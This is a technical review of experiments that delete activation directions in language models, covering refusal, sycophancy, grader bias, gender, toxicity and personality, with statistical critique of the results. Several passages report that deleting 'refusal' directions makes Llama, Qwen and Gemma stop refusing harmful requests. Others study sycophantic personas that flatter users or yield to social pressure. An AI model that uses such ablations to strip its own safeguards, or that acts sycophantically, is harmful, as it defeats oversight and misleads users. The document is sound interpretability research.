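| 95% interval | – | 0.77–0.91 | 0.71–0.87 | 0.85–0.96 | 0.56–0.75 | 0.06–0.17 | 0.01–0.08 |
| Refusal rate, random directions | – | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.95 |

Qwen-2.5-7B started at 0.96 and fell to 0.92, 0.54, 0.24, 0.06, 0.01 and 0.01 at the same values of k. Gemma-2-9B started at 0.99, and deleting one direction brought it close to zero.

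Testing only k = 5 would suggest that Llama's refusals hardly depend on these directions, because removing them gave about the same refusal rate as removing random ones, and that Qwen's depend on them heavily. At k = 20, the results for the two models were similar.

### Is the rebound on Llama real?

Llama's refusal rate rises from 0.80 at k = 3 to 0.92 at k = 5. The two intervals overlap slightly, between 0.85 and 0.87, but two rates can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap. If we treat the 80 and 92 refusals as coming from separate samples of 100, the difference in standard errors is

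z = 0.12 / √(2 × 0.86 × 0.14 / 100) ≈ 2.4,

where 0.86 is the average of the two rates. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about 1.4% of the time. But the curve has six steps, and this one attracts attention because it is the only one that goes up. Multiplying by six, a standard correction for looking at several steps, gives about 9%.

The random curve has a similar rise, from 0.87 at k = 20 to 0.95 at k = 50 (z ≈ 2.0), and there is little reason to look for a mechanism behind it.

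If Nakamura used the same 100 requests at every k, a better test is to compare the number that switched to refusal between k = 3 and k = 5 with the number that switched away from it. The model failed to refuse 20 requests at k = 3 and 8 at k = 5, so the first number is at most 20, the second is at most 8, and the difference is 12. The p-value is 0.0005 if 12 switched to refusal and none switched away, and 0.036 if 20 switched to refusal and 8 switched away. Multiplied by six, these become 0.003 and 0.21, so the rebound could be well established or quite possibly noise, depending on counts that the paper doesn't give. Nakamura has released answers for both values of k, so other researchers could probably obtain at least some of these counts.

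*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) reports such counts for a response pattern it calls derailing. In one of its two tests, deleting a direction reduced derailed answers from 21 to 9 out of 50. Fourteen items stopped derailing and two started (p = 0.004). Deleting a random direction changed the wording of 42 answers, but only four items switched between derailing and not derailing.

The rise is only 12 answers, so scoring errors could matter. Nakamura reports that a second automatic judge agreed with all 150 of the scores it checked, 50 each at k = 0, 3 and 5. But the paper describes seven answers that the judge counted as complying even though they contained refusal wording. If the first method counts any such wording as a refusal, the two should have disagreed on those seven.

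### Deleting the directions one at a time

Nakamura also deleted each of Llama's first five directions on its own. The refusal rate was 0.84 without v1, 0.99 without v2, and 0.94 without any one of v3, v4 and v5. Deleting v1 alone is the same edit as k = 1 in the sweep, which gave 0.85, a difference of one answer.

The paper attributes the rebound to deleting v1 and one weak direction together with v2, which had almost no effect when deleted alone. This doesn't explain a rise that appears only when v4 and v5 are deleted too, since v1, v2 and v3 are already deleted at k = 3.

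If the separate effects added up, deleting the first three directions would change the number of refusals from 97 to 97 − 13 + 2 − 3 = 83, which is close to the observed 80. Deleting v4 and v5 as well would lower the predicted number to 77, but the observed number is 92. Either v4 and v5 have a different effect once the first three are gone, or the rise from 80 to 92 is noise.

This kind of interaction could arise if the model refuses whenever some internal score exceeds a threshold, and deleting v4 raises that score. In the unedited model, 97 of the 100 requests are already above the threshold, so deleting v4 can add at most three refusals. After the first three deletions, 20 requests are below the threshold, and the same increase in the score could push many of them back above it. The small drops in refusals after deleting v4 or v5 alone are evidence against this explanation, but three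 answers are too few to rule it out.

Because of this ceiling, the rate of 0.99 for v2 is also ambiguous. v2 may have no effect, or it may suppress refusals in a way the test can't detect because almost every request is already refused. A sweep that recorded a continuous score as well as the yes-or-no outcome could distinguish these cases.

### What random directions control for

In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) show that the usual random control can be too weak. They studied how two small Qwen models classify tweets as positive or negative. For each of eight emotions, they took the average activation for texts expressing it and subtracted the average for the other seven. The eight resulting directions span seven dimensions.

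Deleting this emotion subspace from the smaller model lowered its accuracy by 9.33 points, from 87.17% to 77.83%, while deleting seven random directions lowered it by only 0.78 points. But the emotion deletion also removed more of the activation's squared length, 4.66% compared with 0.77%. Khan and colleagues therefore weakened the emotion deletion separately for each text until it removed as much squared length as the random one. The weakened deletion lowered accuracy by 2.39 points more than the random deletion, averaged over 50 random subspaces, with a 95% interval from 1.21 to 3.67. On the larger model, the full emotion deletion lowered accuracy by 9.67 points, but the weakened one lowered it by only 1.10 points more than the random deletion. On film reviews, this difference was about 0.6 points for both models and was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

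The 9.33 points and the 2.39 points measure different things. The matched test measures whether a change of a given size does more harm along the emotion directions than along random ones. To match the sizes on the smaller model, it removes only about 40% of the emotion component, since 0.4² × 4.66% is roughly 0.77%. The full deletion could be compared with a larger random one. A random subspace of k dimensions holds on average k/d of an activation's squared length. Since d is 896 in this model, removing about 42 random directions would remove 4.66%.

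Each Llama-3.1-8B activation has 4,096 entries, so 50 random directions hold only about 1.2% of its squared length on average. The flat row for random directions in the refusal table shows that the number of deleted directions can't explain the collapse at k = 20. The row doesn't show what an equally large change to the activations would do, because Nakamura doesn't report how much of the activation the singular directions held.

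The same limitation applies to two tests of sentiment that delete only one set of directions. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) found that deleting the trained sentiment directions at every layer reduced the model's preference for the right answer over the wrong one by 71%, while deleting random directions changed it by less than 1%. In *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026), deleting one direction lowered three models' accuracy by between 5 and 37 points, while deleting random directions "of identical size" lowered it by at most 0.88 points. Activations can have larger components along one direction than another even when the two directions have the same length.

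Results can also vary between random subspaces of the same size. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) swept over the number of random directions in a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. Keeping only three random directions sometimes left the model's performance as good as before and sometimes made it much worse. A sweep therefore needs several random subspaces at each k.

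### A small network with a planted rule

In a language model, nobody knows in advance how many directions a behaviour occupies. Nakamura therefore also trained small networks with 20 inputs, x1 to x20, and layers 128 units wide. The networks first learned to output 1 when x4x5 is greater than x6x7, and 0 otherwise. Further training added the rule that the output must be 0 when x1, x2 and x3 are all greater than 1. Compliance is the share of inputs meeting this condition for which the network outputs 0.

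One version implemented the rule by adding a single direction to the activations. Its effective rank, the number of directions that hold 95% of the energy, was 1/128 of the width (0.008), as expected for a single direction. The other versions learned the rule through fine-tuning, sometimes with a penalty to encourage changes spread over more directions. Each compliance value in the table is an average over three training runs.

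| | Ordinary fine-tuning | Spread, strength 0.5 | Spread, strength 5 | Spread, strength 15 | Spread, strength 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective rank / width | 0.175 | 0.332 | 0.400 | 0.404 | 0.405 |
| Compliance at k = 0 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| k = 1 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| k = 3 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| k = 10 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
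| k = 20 | 0.76 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.34 |
| k = 40 | 0.26 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| k = 80 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.14 |

At strengths 5 and 50, the fine-tuning changes have the same effective rank, about 51 directions. But the strength-5 network complies fully after losing 80 directions, while the strength-50 network collapses by the time it has lost 40, so effective rank alone can't be used to predict how a network responds to deletion. Nakamura interprets the strength-5 network as robust and the strength-50 network as brittle, and concludes that training a model to have a higher effective rank does not make its behaviour more robust.

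The compliance scores don't show that the first network kept the rule. For inputs drawn as in this experiment, x4x5 exceeds x6x7 half the time, whatever x1 to x3 are. A network that lost the rule but still performed the original task would therefore comply on about 50% of the test inputs. Compliance of 0.07 or 0.10 means the network outputs 1 for nearly all test inputs, and compliance of 1.00 means it always outputs 0. Large deletions may have left both networks giving nearly constant answers, which happened to be right in one case and wrong in the other.

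At strength 5, compliance rises from 0.86 to 1.00 as more directions are deleted, which fits this explanation better than the idea that a rule survives the damage. The paper reports neither accuracy on the original task after the deletions nor a random control for these networks. Either would help settle the question.

### Why energy order is not causal order

A direction's energy doesn't measure how strongly the later layers respond to it. Suppose every pair differs by 10 along one direction and by 1 along another, and a fixed linear read-out weights the first by 0.01 and the second by 2. The first direction has 100 times the energy of the second but contributes 0.1 to the output gap, while the second contributes 2.

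Llama's refusals depend heavily on directions that rank low by energy. Deleting directions 11 to 20 lowers the refusal rate from 0.66 to 0.10, although 12 directions hold 95% of the energy on average across layers. Nakamura finds that the top direction mostly reflects a shift that training produced on both harmless and harmful text. Such a shift can have high energy without determining which requests the model refuses.

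Training can also give two equally necessary features very different shares of the variance. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) trained networks to report an easy and a hard feature of the input. The hard features accounted for less of the variance, and much smaller changes to the activations could reverse the network's answers about them.

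Ranking by total variance instead of by differences has the same problem. In *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026), two of GPT-2's 768 dimensions held 90% of the variance after an early layer. Keeping only the top eight, with about 95% of the variance, raised perplexity to 3,441, so the model depended on the remaining 5%. The paper defines a direction's importance as its variance times the output's sensitivity to it. But it finds roughly equal sensitivity in all directions, which would make importance just as concentrated as variance. The perplexity result is therefore more convincing than the proposed explanation.

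A direction may have high variance because of a few extreme values that carry little information. Delisle and Tan deleted single principal components of the activations and measured the loss on text, where lower is better.

| Edit | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.600 | 2.578 | 2.759 |
| First component deleted | 4.610 | 8.443 | 3.089 |
| First component set to its average for the position | 2.600 | 4.437 | 2.761 |
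| Second component deleted | 2.747 | 2.575 | 2.665 |
| Random direction deleted | 2.599 | 2.585 | 2.759 |

Llama's predictions depend on the first component having roughly its usual value at each position, but any further variation in it makes no measurable difference to the loss. Qwen's predictions do depend on some of that variation. Deleting Gemma's second component slightly improved the model's predictions. A component's rank by variance could not have predicted the large effect of deleting Llama's first component or the small benefit of deleting Gemma's second.

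Researchers can order directions by sensitivity instead. *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) calculates how a small change in the final activation would alter the log-probability of each toxic word the model had produced, then stacks these gradients into a matrix and takes its top singular directions. Subtracting part of the activation's component in this subspace reduced Mistral-7B's toxicity from 50.39% to 31.39%, while perplexity rose from 7.71 to 9.19. On GPT-2 medium, toxicity hardly changed, from 54.25% to 53.93%, whereas the edit from Uppaal and colleagues, which uses activation differences, lowered it to 24.49% in the same evaluation. Sensitivity measures how the output would respond to a change along a direction, which energy does not, but it doesn't measure how much toxic and non-toxic texts differ there.

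Singh and colleagues swept the strength of the deletion, from a small fraction of the component up to all of it, rather than the number of directions, k. Toxicity fell steadily as the strength increased, and perplexity rose sharply above a strength of about 0.7. This doesn't imply that toxicity would also fall steadily as k increases. With a fixed linear read-out, increasing the strength shrinks the contributions of all the chosen directions by the same proportion, so the signed output gap changes linearly. Increasing k removes additional contributions, which can be positive or negative, so the gap can move in either direction.

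### Sweeps on gender, toxicity and language identity

Gender and toxicity are popular test cases, but surprisingly few sweeps on them measure a model's output. Kresin and colleagues' WEAT curves rise at some values of k, but they describe word embeddings. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compared 35 rounds of INLP with deleting a single direction, the difference between the class means. The extra rounds had further effects, which the paper tested and attributed to the loss of dimensions rather than the removal of subtler gender information. A gender score that keeps changing at large k may therefore be measuring general damage.

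van der Wal, Jumelet and colleagues (2022), in *The Birth of Bias*, give a reason why the first few deletions could treat the two genders differently. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia and found that one entry of its word vectors predicted a word's gender with about 90% accuracy, compared with about 93% for the whole vector. This entry mainly distinguished female words from the rest, while the other entries together mainly distinguished male words. Deleting the strongest gender signal first would thus remove more of what marks words as female than of what marks them as male. They warn that a simple correction could introduce a new bias for this reason.

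*Simple Text Detoxification by Identifying a Linear Toxic Subspace* (2021) increased the number of deleted principal components and settled on deleting the first seven, because deleting each further component changed the sentence vectors less. That decline largely follows from ordering the components by their singular values, so it doesn't show that the later components matter less to what a model writes.

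The clearest rebound comes from language identity. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026) trained a linear classifier to identify the language from a model's activations on 250 mathematics problems in 11 languages. They used a separate set of translated problems to find the directions to delete. For each problem, they subtracted the average activation across its translations from each language's activation, then took the principal components of the differences.

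On a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the classifier's accuracy rose from 92.5% with 10 directions deleted to 99.5% with 100 deleted. That is about 190 more correct answers out of 2,750 activations, far too many to attribute to chance. The classifier stayed fixed and was applied directly to the edited activations, so neither later layers nor normalisation can explain the rise. Some of the later directions must have been pushing the classifier toward wrong answers once the first ten were gone. A classifier retrained after each deletion was at least 99.7% accurate in every test, as expected if the language remained easy to identify from the activations throughout.

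Punglia and colleagues also included a control that most sweeps lack, deleting the ten directions with the highest variance, found without using language labels. On the other three models, this lowered the fixed classifier's accuracy to between 19% and 36%, about as much as deleting ten directions computed from the languages' average activations (24% to 36%). Deleting random directions left the fixed classifier's accuracy at 100% for every k, so with only that control, they might have attributed these drops to the removal of language information in particular.

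They then edited Qwen2.5-7B while it solved the problems, weakening the language component in the middle layers and strengthening it in the later ones. Without an edit, 62.62% of its answers were both correct and in the language of the question. The best setting used one direction and raised that share to 64.22%. The setting with the most correct answers used ten directions, but the model often switched to another language, and only 53.82% of its answers met both conditions. The two settings also differed in the strength of the edit, so the number of directions may not explain the gap. The 1.6-point gain comes from the best of 37 settings, which was chosen and scored on the same problems, and Punglia and colleagues say it needs confirmation on new problems.

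## Tests of sufficiency and necessity: when a concept is spread out

A sweep deletes directions from a model that already shows a behaviour, to test whether the behaviour depends on them. Researchers also run the opposite test, adding the same directions to a model that doesn't show the behaviour to see whether it appears. When the two tests disagree, researchers often conclude that the concept is "distributed". That word can refer to several different arrangements, which would give different results as k grows.

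### Adding a subspace and deleting it

Let h be the activation in a neutral run and h + δ the activation in a run that shows the behaviour. In the sufficiency test, the researcher adds only the part of δ inside the chosen subspace, V_k V_k^T δ, to the neutral run. The score is the share of the full change in output that this produces. In the necessity test, the researcher deletes the subspace from the run that shows the behaviour. The score is the share of the behaviour that disappears.

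Suppose the output is a fixed linear function of the activation with weights w, and the deletion returns each component to its neutral value. Both scores then equal

(w · V_k V_k^T δ) / (w · δ),

because adding this part of δ raises the output by exactly as much as removing it lowers the output. The scores stay equal if other tokens also contribute, as long as the contributions simply add up. So if one score is near 1 and the other near 0, either the contributions combine in a non-linear way or the researcher measured the two scores differently.

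Tests of sufficiency and necessity can disagree when a behavior depends on a threshold. Suppose two signals each have strength 1 in a flattering run and 0 in a neutral one, and the model flatters the user whenever their sum is at least 1. Adding one signal to the neutral run produces flattery, but deleting one from the flattering run doesn't stop it, because the other still meets the threshold. If the threshold were 2, deleting either signal would stop the flattery, but adding only one to the neutral run wouldn't produce it.

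### Four meanings of "distributed"

A concept may be spread across many directions of similar energy. If ten directions contribute equally to a linear output, deleting each one removes a tenth of the effect. Similar energies may also mean that the paired texts differ in several ways at once. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues, 2026) argues that one activation difference can combine several concepts.

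A model may also hold redundant copies of a concept, each sufficient on its own, as in the example with a threshold of 1. If two copies rise and fall together in every contrast pair, singular value decomposition combines them into a single direction, like (1, 1) in Jiang's two-coordinate example, and deleting v1 removes both. Redundancy within one activation therefore makes the method fail only if the copies vary independently across the pairs.

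When the concept is spread over layers or tokens, deleting directions in one place leaves it intact elsewhere. Increasing k in that place eventually stops helping, and the researcher has to delete directions in more places instead.

A concept can also be coded non-linearly. Suppose two coordinates are each +1 or −1, and the concept is whether their signs agree. Texts with the concept have activations (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and texts without it have (1, −1) or (−1, 1). Both classes have mean (0, 0), so a linear probe cannot separate them. Contrast pairs that flip one coordinate at a time give two singular directions, with equal energy if the flips are equally common, and deleting either direction destroys the concept. But adding a fixed vector does not reliably create it. Adding (2, 0) turns (−1, 1) into (1, 1), which has the concept, but turns (1, −1) into (3, −1), which does not.

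| Arrangement | Deleting more directions in one place | Adding the directions to a neutral run |
|---|---|---|
| Many directions of similar energy | Steady decline | Effect grows with k |
| Redundant copies that vary independently | No change, then a sudden drop | One copy is enough |
| Spread over layers or tokens | Levels off above zero | Partial effect, unless one place is enough |
| Non-linear coding | Can drop after one deletion | Works on some inputs and fails on others |

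These are ideal cases. Contributions with opposite signs can make the effect non-monotone in any of them.

### Three modes of sycophancy

Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, ran both tests on the chat version of Gemma-2-9B. They wrote a neutral persona and one for each of three modes of sycophancy: agreeing out of warmth, flattering people to win approval, and yielding to avoid conflict. Each prompt began with a persona, written as a fixed paragraph, followed by one of 948 situations involving social pressure, such as a manager asking for approval of misleading results. For each situation and mode, they subtracted the last token's activation under the neutral persona from its activation under the sycophantic one. They then found the principal components of these differences for each mode.

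For the sufficiency test, they projected a mode's mean difference onto its top eight components at layer 18 and added the result to neutral runs. This recovered 0.86 of the shift for warmth, 0.98 for approval-seeking and 0.40 for conflict avoidance. For the necessity test, they deleted the top 32 components at layer 22 and got scores of 0.063, 0.008 and 0.012. They conclude that the components summarise each mode well, but the model represents the modes redundantly and does not need these components.

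The sufficiency scores depend heavily on the number of components. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over situations.

| Components added | Warmth | Approval-seeking | Conflict avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 ± 2.38 | 0.36 ± 0.29 | 0.57 ± 2.53 |
| 4 | 1.21 ± 3.31 | 0.92 ± 0.34 | 1.53 ± 5.55 |
| 8 | 0.86 ± 2.30 | 0.98 ± 0.34 | 0.40 ± 2.32 |
| 16 | 0.89 ± 1.45 | 0.77 ± 0.26 | 0.12 ± 3.32 |
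| 32 | 0.77 ± 1.38 | 0.77 ± 0.24 | 0.55 ± 2.01 |

Jain and colleagues call eight components the most stable point for comparison, but the standard deviations are smallest at 32. The conflict avoidance persona ranks first at four components but last at eight. The researchers consider its scores unreliable because it barely shifts the activations from the neutral ones, and dividing by a small shift gives erratic ratios.

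The scores for approval-seeking vary much less, and fall from 0.98 to 0.77 between 8 and 16 components. Even with 100 situations, that would be a drop of about five standard errors. The additional components of the mean difference evidently push the output back toward neutral, so the effect of adding directions can be non-monotone, as it can be for deleting them.

### What a necessity score of 1 would require

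Jain and colleagues measure necessity with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. They compare the model's next-token probabilities before and after each edit:

necessity = (KL_deleted − KL_random) / (KL_zeroed − KL_random).

KL_random is the KL divergence after deleting the same number of random directions, and KL_zeroed is the divergence after setting the layer's whole output to zero. Zeroing the output removes information about grammar and topic as well as sycophancy, so an edit that removed only the sycophancy would score far below 1.

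We can roughly estimate how far below from two other results in the paper. The first uses the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer's activation. At layer 40, near the end of the model, the predictions under the three sycophantic personas differ from the neutral ones by KL divergences of 0.11, 0.10 and 0.05. The second is the effect of disabling ten attention heads, which the paper reports both as a KL divergence and as a percentage of the effect of zeroing a layer. From those two figures, we can calculate that zeroing gives divergences of about 1.6, 3.2 and 3.6.

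If the same values apply to the necessity test, an edit that made the sycophantic run's predictions identical to the neutral run's would score about 0.07 for warmth, 0.03 for approval-seeking and 0.01 for conflict avoidance. The measured scores were 0.063, 0.008 and 0.012, so warmth and conflict avoidance scored about as high as complete removal could. The estimate is crude, because layer 40 is not the final output and the ten heads may not have the same baseline as the deleted components. An edit can also change the predictions by this much without making them neutral. Still, a score below 0.07 is weak evidence that the components are unnecessary.

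Jain and colleagues also tried replacing PCA with independent component analysis, a method for finding statistically independent components. The score for approval-seeking rose from 0.008 to 0.068, while the other two scores barely changed.

The test also covers only the next token, whereas sycophancy is a property of the whole answer. In one of the paper's examples, a doctor praises a patient who has private doubts about her treatment. The neutral and conflict-avoiding answers both begin by calling the doctor kind, but only the neutral one then raises questions, so removing the sycophancy completely might not change the first word. The paper also uses another language model to score whole answers for sycophancy, and the three sycophantic personas score 0.87 to 0.94 while the neutral one scores 0.35. Scoring whole answers after the deletion would test necessity more directly.

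### Redundancy, or information at other tokens?

The deletion changes only the last token's activation at one layer, so later layers can copy the persona's influence back from the tokens of the persona's text, whose activations are unchanged. At least one head in layer 22 attends to this text from the last token, and its attention to the text is 22 to 23 percentage points higher under the sycophantic personas than under the neutral one. If later heads do the same, the concept is spread over tokens rather than stored in spare copies at the last token, and deleting the components from all the tokens might have a large effect.

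The paper's algorithm restricts the deletion, but not the addition, to the last token. If the addition changed every token, this difference could produce high sufficiency and low necessity without any redundancy.

The results by layer only partly fit this explanation. If later layers restore what the deletion removed, necessity scores should rise with depth, because fewer layers remain to restore it. Scores do rise from at most 0.0025 at layer 18 to up to 0.063 at layer 22, but they fall below 0.01 again at layers 30 and 34. The scale may contribute to this fall, since zeroing a late layer also leaves the model fewer layers in which to recover.

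Jain and colleagues also cite attention heads as evidence of redundancy. Disabling two heads in layer 22 together gave a KL divergence of 0.004, although their separate effects added up to 0.019. They call such heads mutual backups. But if two heads back each other up, disabling one should have little effect and disabling both should have a large one, so the joint effect should exceed the sum rather than fall below it.

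A ratio above or below 1 does not show that the heads interact. For small changes, the KL divergence grows with the square of the change in the output scores. Two heads whose effects simply add can therefore have a joint KL divergence from zero, if they change the scores in opposite directions, to twice the sum of their separate KL divergences, if they change the scores in the same direction. All the pairs in the paper fall within this range, with ratios from 0.16 to 1.74.

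A simpler reason for the low necessity scores may be that the deletion left the difference between sycophantic and neutral runs intact. Jain and colleagues removed the top ten components at layer 18 and tested whether a probe could still identify the persona. The probe recognised every neutral run but only 41%, 29% and 31% of the runs in the three sycophantic modes, about what guessing among the three would give. So the deletion removed the information about which sycophantic mode was present, but the probe could still tell sycophantic runs from neutral ones. Deleting the components should make neutral runs harder to recognise, because the components were built from differences from the neutral persona. Jain and colleagues instead give that construction as the reason they expected the perfect score for neutral runs.

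The PCA may have subtracted the mean difference first, in which case its components could leave out much of the shift that all situations share. They can't have left out all of it, because adding the mean difference's projection onto them changed the output. Besides redundancy, at least three things could therefore explain the low necessity scores: the scale, the untouched tokens, and a sycophantic shift that remained after the deletion.

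### Bias in models that grade answers

The spectrum alone may not show whether a concept is compact enough to control. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied language models that grade answers from 1 to 10, and added cues that should not affect the grade. For example, Llama-3.1-8B graded answers 1.56 points lower on average with a note that 87% of reviewers found the answer unhelpful. They took the answers whose grades changed by at least two points when a cue was added, and computed the difference between the last-token activations at layer 25 with and without the cue.

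For the five kinds of bias analysed this way, the first principal component explained 39% to 47% of the variance in these differences, the first three explained 71% to 79%, and the first five explained 83% to 89%. (The paper's text gives the last range for "3-to-5" dimensions, but its table supports it only for five.) The differences were centred, so these percentages describe how the shift varies between answers and exclude the average shift that a cue causes.

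Each intervention added or subtracted a single direction at one layer. The table shows how far the grades moved, measured by the 1-Wasserstein distance between the distributions of grades before and after. This distance equals the size of the change in the average grade if all the grades rise or all fall.

| Bias | The cue itself | Its own direction | Directions of other biases | Random directions |
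|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' disapproval | 1.66 | 3.43 | 1.38 | 0.31 |
| Author's social group | 1.45 | 2.65 | 1.04 | 0.28 |
| Doubts about citations | 0.78 | 1.62 | 0.71 | 0.21 |

Adding one direction moved the grades about twice as much as the cue did, and much more than adding a random direction of the same length. This is good evidence of sufficiency. Part of the effect is not specific to the bias, since adding another bias's direction had about 40% as much effect. For reviewers' disapproval, the best result came from adding a very long vector at layer 31, where few layers remain to counteract it.

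Xu and colleagues never varied the number of directions or deleted a subspace, so the components after the first played no part in the result. Their interventions therefore do not show that a concept can be controlled because a few components hold most of its variance. For doubts about citations, the best direction came from a classifier rather than from PCA. A useful test would add or delete the first component, then the first three, five and ten, and check whether the change in the grades follows their share of the variance.

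Xu and colleagues subtracted a bias direction from answers with a cue, which reversed 52% to 62% of the shift in grades, or 45% to 54% on pairs not used to find the direction. This does not test necessity, because subtracting a constant shifts every activation equally and would presumably also raise the grade of an answer without a cue. They claim only sufficiency, and mention erasing the subspace as an alternative.

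### Two gender directions in GPT-2

The method used to find a direction can matter as much as the number of directions removed. Fabien Roger compared two ways of finding a single gender direction in a 48-layer version of GPT-2, editing the activations between layers 23 and 24. The first direction came from a linear classifier trained to distinguish sentences about men from sentences about women. After Roger deleted it, a new classifier still reached 90% accuracy, down from 95%, and the model's output barely changed. The second direction came from the adversarial method behind R-LACE. Deleting it reduced accuracy to about 50% and changed the output much more, with the model sometimes writing "she" where "he" was more appropriate.

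The classifier's direction and the adversarial direction had a cosine of 0.6, and k was 1 for both. Roger also found this contrast for left-wing and right-wing politics. The two groups' activations separate cleanly along the classifier's direction but lie close together. Along the adversarial direction, they lie further apart but overlap more. Singular value decomposition also favours large differences, so the result is a reason to prefer directions built from differences over a classifier's weights.

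Shauli Ravfogel, first author on the INLP and R-LACE papers, replied that this gap had surprised the team too. R-LACE began as an attempt to prove that INLP was optimal. For some quantities, including explained variance, removing the directions that capture the most also leaves the least. Ravfogel and colleagues found that this does not hold for a classifier's logistic loss. Singular directions have this property for energy, but nothing guarantees it for a language model's output.

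Ravfogel also pointed out that a classifier keeps its full accuracy if we discard everything except its direction, since it uses nothing else. The direction is sufficient for that classifier, but a new classifier can do nearly as well without it. According to Ravfogel, INLP has to remove many directions even on its own training data, so poor generalisation to new texts can't fully explain why a direction can be sufficient but not necessary.

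The evidence about the model's output comes from small samples. For one prompt about someone called Ezra, the unedited model used "he" in all three continuations. It used "he" in two of three after Roger set the component along the adversarial direction to its median, and in none after Roger reversed the component. If the edit had no effect, a difference as large as three to zero would occur about one time in ten. On the smaller model GPT-Neo-125M, the adversarial method found a direction with extremely large activations, and editing it damaged the model's abilities on every subject. A large effect on the output therefore doesn't show that a direction represents gender.

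### High variance and personality traits

Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, compared the direction of greatest variance with directions that predict personality. They had Llama 3.3 70B answer a 50-item questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters, to score each character on the Big Five traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and openness. They then gave the model each character's self-description, asked it ten unrelated questions and recorded the activations. For each trait, they averaged the activations of characters with the same score and used linear regression to find a direction that predicts the score.

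At the prompt's last token, the top singular direction was almost perpendicular to the regression direction. Regression finds the filter described in an earlier section, whose weights can be nearly perpendicular to a direction strongly related to the trait. The result is therefore not enough to conclude, as Frising and Balcells suggest, that the direction of greatest variance contains no information about the traits.

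In the two-coordinate example from *LEACE*, where x2 = x1 + z, the filter for z is (−1, 1). The direction of greatest variance, about (0.53, 0.85), is 77 degrees away from the filter, but the component along that direction still has a correlation of 0.53 with z. Measuring how the component along each singular direction correlates with the trait scores would be a better check.

The regression directions are also not unique. Each trait has ten items with five possible answers, so there are at most 41 different scores and 41 averaged activations. Since an activation has thousands of entries, many directions can fit these averages equally well. The directions Frising and Balcells found still captured something general, because they also separated adjectives associated with opposite ends of each trait.

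When they tried to steer the model by adding directions, neither the top singular direction nor the regression direction from the last token had a reliable effect, so this failure is not specific to singular directions. The regression direction from the average over the prompt did change which statements about extraversion the model chose, but the effect disappeared when the prompt also described a character. Information elsewhere in the prompt can evidently override an edit, and this may also have happened in the sycophancy experiment.

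Frising and Balcells examined only the top direction and deleted nothing. Their results are a reason not to assume that the direction with the most variance represents the trait, but they don't show how many directions a trait occupies or whether deleting the first k would remove it.

### When no single k works

A concept has no consistent k when the k that works on one set of prompts, one layer or one model fails on another by more than sampling error. A researcher has to decide in advance what counts as working. For example, they could require that the deletion at least halves the effect, reduces it clearly more than deleting random directions does, and does little damage to other abilities.

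The researcher should also find the directions again for each new set of prompts, layer or model, while keeping the number of directions, k, fixed. If the old directions fail on new prompts, the problem may be the directions themselves rather than k. The researcher should test other values of k too, because the smallest k that works may differ between two models even when a larger k works on both.

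Nakamura's refusal sweeps meet the criterion for small k. After 10 deletions, the refusal rates of Qwen and Llama differed by 60 points, far more than sampling error could explain, which rules out a shared small k. After 20, both rates were 10% or less, so a larger shared k remains possible.

Nguyen and Tan's race subspace did not transfer from running text to lists, but they did not test a subspace of the same size found from the lists. The failure could therefore be due to which directions they removed rather than how many (k).

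Jain and colleagues' results only suggest that k is inconsistent. No deletion in their necessity test had a large effect, so they had no working k to try on other prompts. They also wrote 80 situations without personas, 20 for each mode and 20 neutral ones. The mode directions from these situations had cosines of only 0.08 to 0.12 with those from the persona prompts, so deleting one direction would remove about 1% of the other's squared length. Deleting the directions from the persona prompts would probably fail on the new situations, but the researchers did not test this.

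The evidence from Xu and colleagues is mixed, and it also concerns the directions themselves rather than how many there are. After they aligned the activation spaces of three models, the directions for the same bias had cosines of 0.47 to 0.62 between models, so directions from one model would probably work less well in another. The directions transferred better between question sets within Llama-3.1-8B. On three sets that weren't used to find them, they predicted which answers would lose at least a point because of a cue, with an AUC of 0.82.

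## How the number of directions is chosen

Some rules for choosing k, the number of directions to remove, use only the singular values of the difference matrix. Another uses the number of categories in the concept, and others use the measured effects of the edit. These rules often give different values of k for the same data. The singular values also depend on earlier decisions, such as how to format the texts and whether to centre the matrix.

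### A fixed number

The simplest method is to fix the number of directions, k, in advance, usually after a small trial, on the assumption that one number suits every model and layer. Jahan compared 1, 2, 4 and 8 directions per attention head in a pilot on BERT, then used four for every selected head in all four models to avoid tuning each model separately. The results for the other three models therefore can't be due to a k chosen to suit them. But four may be too many for some heads and too few for others. Jahan lists the fixed number as a threat to validity and leaves how to choose it to future work.

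### A share of the energy

The energy rule picks the smallest k for which

(σ1² + ... + σk²) / (sum of all σi²) ≥ τ,

where σi is the ith singular value and τ is a share such as 0.90 or 0.95. With τ = 0.95, k is the effective rank that Nakamura reports. Using it to choose a deletion assumes that directions with little energy have little effect on the model's behaviour, and several experiments described earlier contradict this.

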